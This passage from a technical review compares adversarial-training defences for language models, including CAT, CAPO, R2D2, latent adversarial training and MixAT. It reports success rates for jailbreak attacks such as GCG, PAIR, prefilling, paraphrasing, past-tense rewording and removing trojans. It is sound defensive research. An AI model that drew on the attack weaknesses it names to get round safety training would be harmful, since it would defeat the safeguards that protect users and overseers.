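| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to adversarial suffixes, which is surprising given how different the two look, but it carried over much less well to rewritten requests. A variant called CAPO, which uses a preference loss and no ordinary data, reduced the success rate of all three attacks on Phi-3-Mini to zero, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests.

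CAT and CAPO used far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial prompt, compared with 20 for CAT. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. The headline figure of 299 times less computation compares R2D2 with CAPO. For CAT the ratio is about 700.

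Two further tests bear on the procedure of Shaham, Yamada and Negahban. Training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack lowered GCG's success by only 2.5 points, so the adversarial examples matter. Training with a single attack step of size $\epsilon$ lowered it by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more. One-step training may therefore be enough here, although Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on only one model and against one attack.

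They also found that ordinary benchmarks can miss a loss of usefulness, because many leave out the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, and a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when given a blunt command but agreed when asked politely, because it had partly learned to react to the grammar of the harmful training requests.

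### Perturbing hidden activations

The adversary can also act deeper in the network. In Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the perturbation applies to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers up to that point and $g_\theta$ the rest. Latent adversarial training then solves

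$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Each training step runs the prompt through $f_\theta$, uses PGD to search for the activation perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss on the desired answer, and takes a descent step on the parameters with $\delta$ fixed. Casper and colleagues perturb the activations in the hope of triggering failures for which nobody has found a prompt, though they don't expect an attacker to have access to the activations.

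The early results were mixed. On a classifier that flags descriptions of injuries, latent perturbations improved the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness to human-written attacks by about 1% more than embedding perturbations did. Another experiment tested whether training on clean data could remove trojans, trigger phrases that make a model misbehave, that had been planted in Llama 2. Latent perturbations removed the trojans better with one dataset and embedding perturbations did with another, but some settings of both methods made the trojans more entrenched. These early experiments did not include jailbreaks.

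Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did, after giving the adversary a target. Their attack perturbs the prompt's activations at four layers at once, each within its own limit, to make a harmful answer likely and a refusal unlikely. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they compared it with refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss but no attack:

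| Attack success or benchmark score | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (supplying the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU exam questions | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but only the version with attacks helped against PAIR. In Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments, that version took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. They still found jailbreaks by hand, and they warn that the automatic grader may have counted some failed attacks as successes.

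### Retests with more kinds of attack

*MixAT* (2025) counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds on it, much as AutoAttack does for images. This measure is closer to the worst case, and the earlier methods look far weaker under it. The figures below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, again on 40 harmful requests. The last column gives the percentage the model answered of 250 harmless requests written to sound risky.

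| Training | Paraphrases | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 47.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 30% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, released model | 22.5% | 0% | 40% | 63.6% |
| Latent, retrained | 30% | 17.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 0% | 22.5% | 25% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 0% | 2.5% | 15% | 47.6% |

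CAT stopped most suffixes, but PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests, compared with 67.5% for the original model. Training on paraphrases had the opposite weakness. MixAT first paraphrases the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase, so its perturbation set is

$$\{\,e(x')+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the paraphrases of $x$. Training on paraphrases and perturbed embeddings separately left 37.5% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 25% for MixAT. With 40 requests, the standard error of a 25% rate is about seven points, so this difference could be chance, but the gap between CAT and MixAT is much too large for that.

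MixAT also reports that when all of the adversarial examples were generated from the original model before training began, the share of requests vulnerable to at least one attack rose from 25% to 52.5%.

MixAT therefore does improve on CAT, but the MixAT model refused 60% of the harmless requests. On the same hardware, adding GCG examples raised the estimated cost of training about eightfold, from \$8.30 to \$64.20. The cost of searching over strings remains an obstacle for the field, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) is a recent attempt to make adversarial training cheaper.

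### Does the ball contain any other text?

A low worst-case loss over perturbed embeddings would bound the loss over text if every permitted text lay inside the ball. Write $\mathcal{T}(x)$ for the texts that the attacker may substitute for $x$. If each $x'$ in $\mathcal{T}(x)$ has embeddings $e(x')=e(x)+\delta$ for some permitted $\delta$, then

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{T}(x)}L(\theta,e(x'))\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta,e(x)+\delta),$$

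because the right-hand side is a maximum over a larger set. A certified low value on the right would then rule out every permitted jailbreak of $x$.

CAT's perturbation ball does not contain suffix attacks or single-token replacements. A suffix makes the prompt longer, so its embeddings cannot equal those of the original prompt plus a perturbation. Token replacements are too large. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ relative to the average embedding norm, at 0.05 or 0.075 for the 7-billion-parameter models. Two embeddings of average norm at right angles are 1.41 times that norm apart, about 19 times the larger limit. They would need a cosine similarity above 0.997 to be within it.

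*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) directly checks whether perturbed embeddings correspond to different tokens, although in a different application. It maps each perturbed embedding to the token with the most similar embedding, and recovers the original tokens. The perturbations change the embeddings substantially, but not enough to make another token the closest match. Latent perturbations have the same problem, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, because real inputs cannot produce every pattern of activations.

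A larger ball doesn't solve this, because a ball wide enough to reach every token contains every text of the same length, including harmless requests that the model ought to answer. The model could then achieve a low robust loss only by refusing them all, which is the grey-image problem again. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an attack with no limit on $\epsilon$ broke all of their models. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity in training but limit the number of attack steps, so the real perturbation set is whatever those steps can reach.

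A weaker condition would be enough, namely that for every permitted text, some permitted perturbation raises the loss at least as much, even if that perturbation corresponds to no text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and the loss under GCG, which fits this condition. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models, all versions of Gemma. A correlation also doesn't show that one loss is an upper bound on the other. The success of PAIR against CAT suggests that the condition fails for rewritten requests, unless the continuous loss on those test requests was still high.

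Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical account of why perturbing embeddings during training helps against attacks on the input. They study a transformer with linear attention that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt, and an attacker who alters the last few examples. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows. Their model, however, uses continuous inputs, which a matrix maps to embeddings. Moving an input by a distance $r$ moves its embedding by at most $r$ times the matrix's largest singular value, so a small attack keeps the embedding within a ball around its original position. This guarantee doesn't hold when an attacker replaces discrete tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover that case, which is the hardest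 part of the problem.

Their bound also depends on the matrix's singular values, which should be neither too large nor too small. Fu and Wang extended CAT with a penalty on the variance of these values and report a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six language models under six attacks.

Adversarial training can protect a model against attacks outside the perturbation set used in training, even when the attacks are strings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues in which training on suffixes of one length protected against suffixes of quadratically greater length. The training set therefore need not contain every attack for the model to be robust, but if a continuous perturbation set does not contain the text attacks, a low loss on it gives no guarantee against them.

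### Requests that the training data miss

Some failures need no optimised attack. Hu and colleagues note that models with adversarial training may refuse a request in its usual form but comply when it is put in the past tense or translated. They attribute this to the gap between the training robust loss and the population robust loss. Training on perturbations within a ball around each training prompt protects against changes to those prompts, but does little for phrasings missing from the dataset.

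Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and responses jointly, so it can generate prompts that fit a given harmful response. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective, then ran CAT on the resulting 1,600. They report considerably more robustness than earlier methods.

They also prove that if the robust loss is at most $M$ in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\tau$ in average total variation distance, then the average robust losses over the two distributions differ by at most $2M\tau$. With $M=10$ and $\tau=0.05$, the difference could be as large as 1, more than the 0.69 that separates a safe refusal from a possible failure. Log-probability losses also have no finite $M$ unless they are capped. A larger problem is that the population loss is an average over prompts. If past-tense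 requests are rare, a model can fail on all of them and still have a low average loss, and an attacker who knows this will use only past-tense requests.

### Overconfident text classifiers

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), Latorre and colleagues' correction to the descent step, to classifiers of film reviews and other short texts. The resulting classifiers appeared two to three times as robust as ordinary ones, almost entirely because they were overconfident.

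Text attacks try out changes and keep those that lower the probability of the correct label. If the model gives almost every answer a probability near 100%, the changes barely register and the search loses its way. An attacker can get around this by dividing the model's scores by a constant, called a temperature, chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary text. The attacker finds adversarial examples on this calibrated copy and then uses them on the original model. The table shows accuracy on film reviews before and after this correction, for an attack that replaces words (TextFooler) and one that alters characters (DeepWordBug):

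| Training | Average confidence | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, scores scaled up afterwards | 99.98% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| PGD on embeddings, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 67.0% → 25.7% |

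Scaling up the scores tripled the apparent accuracy under attack, even though it cannot change any of the model's answers. In DDi, the cause was a step that normalises the parameter gradients, since adding this step to ordinary training had a similar effect. The result removes nearly all of the evidence that DDi made these classifiers more robust, but it doesn't refute the theory behind DDi, which concerns the direction of a training step.

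One method in the same experiments uses a perturbation set designed to contain the word replacements made by some attacks. The adversary can choose any weighted average of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, rather than any point in a ball, so the set includes every listed synonym. The method's accuracy was 15.1% under TextFooler, lower than that of ordinary training, and 26.8% under DeepWordBug. The attacks may use replacements outside the synonym lists, and including a replacement in the set does not guarantee robustness to it unless training also makes the worst-case loss low.

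Raising the temperature during training, which forces the network's scores further apart, gave a more durable improvement. With a temperature of 200 and no adversarial examples, accuracy after calibration was 26.8% under TextFooler and 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Adding PGD on the embeddings gave 24.6% and 31.8%, so the min-max part of the training did not measurably contribute to the improvement.
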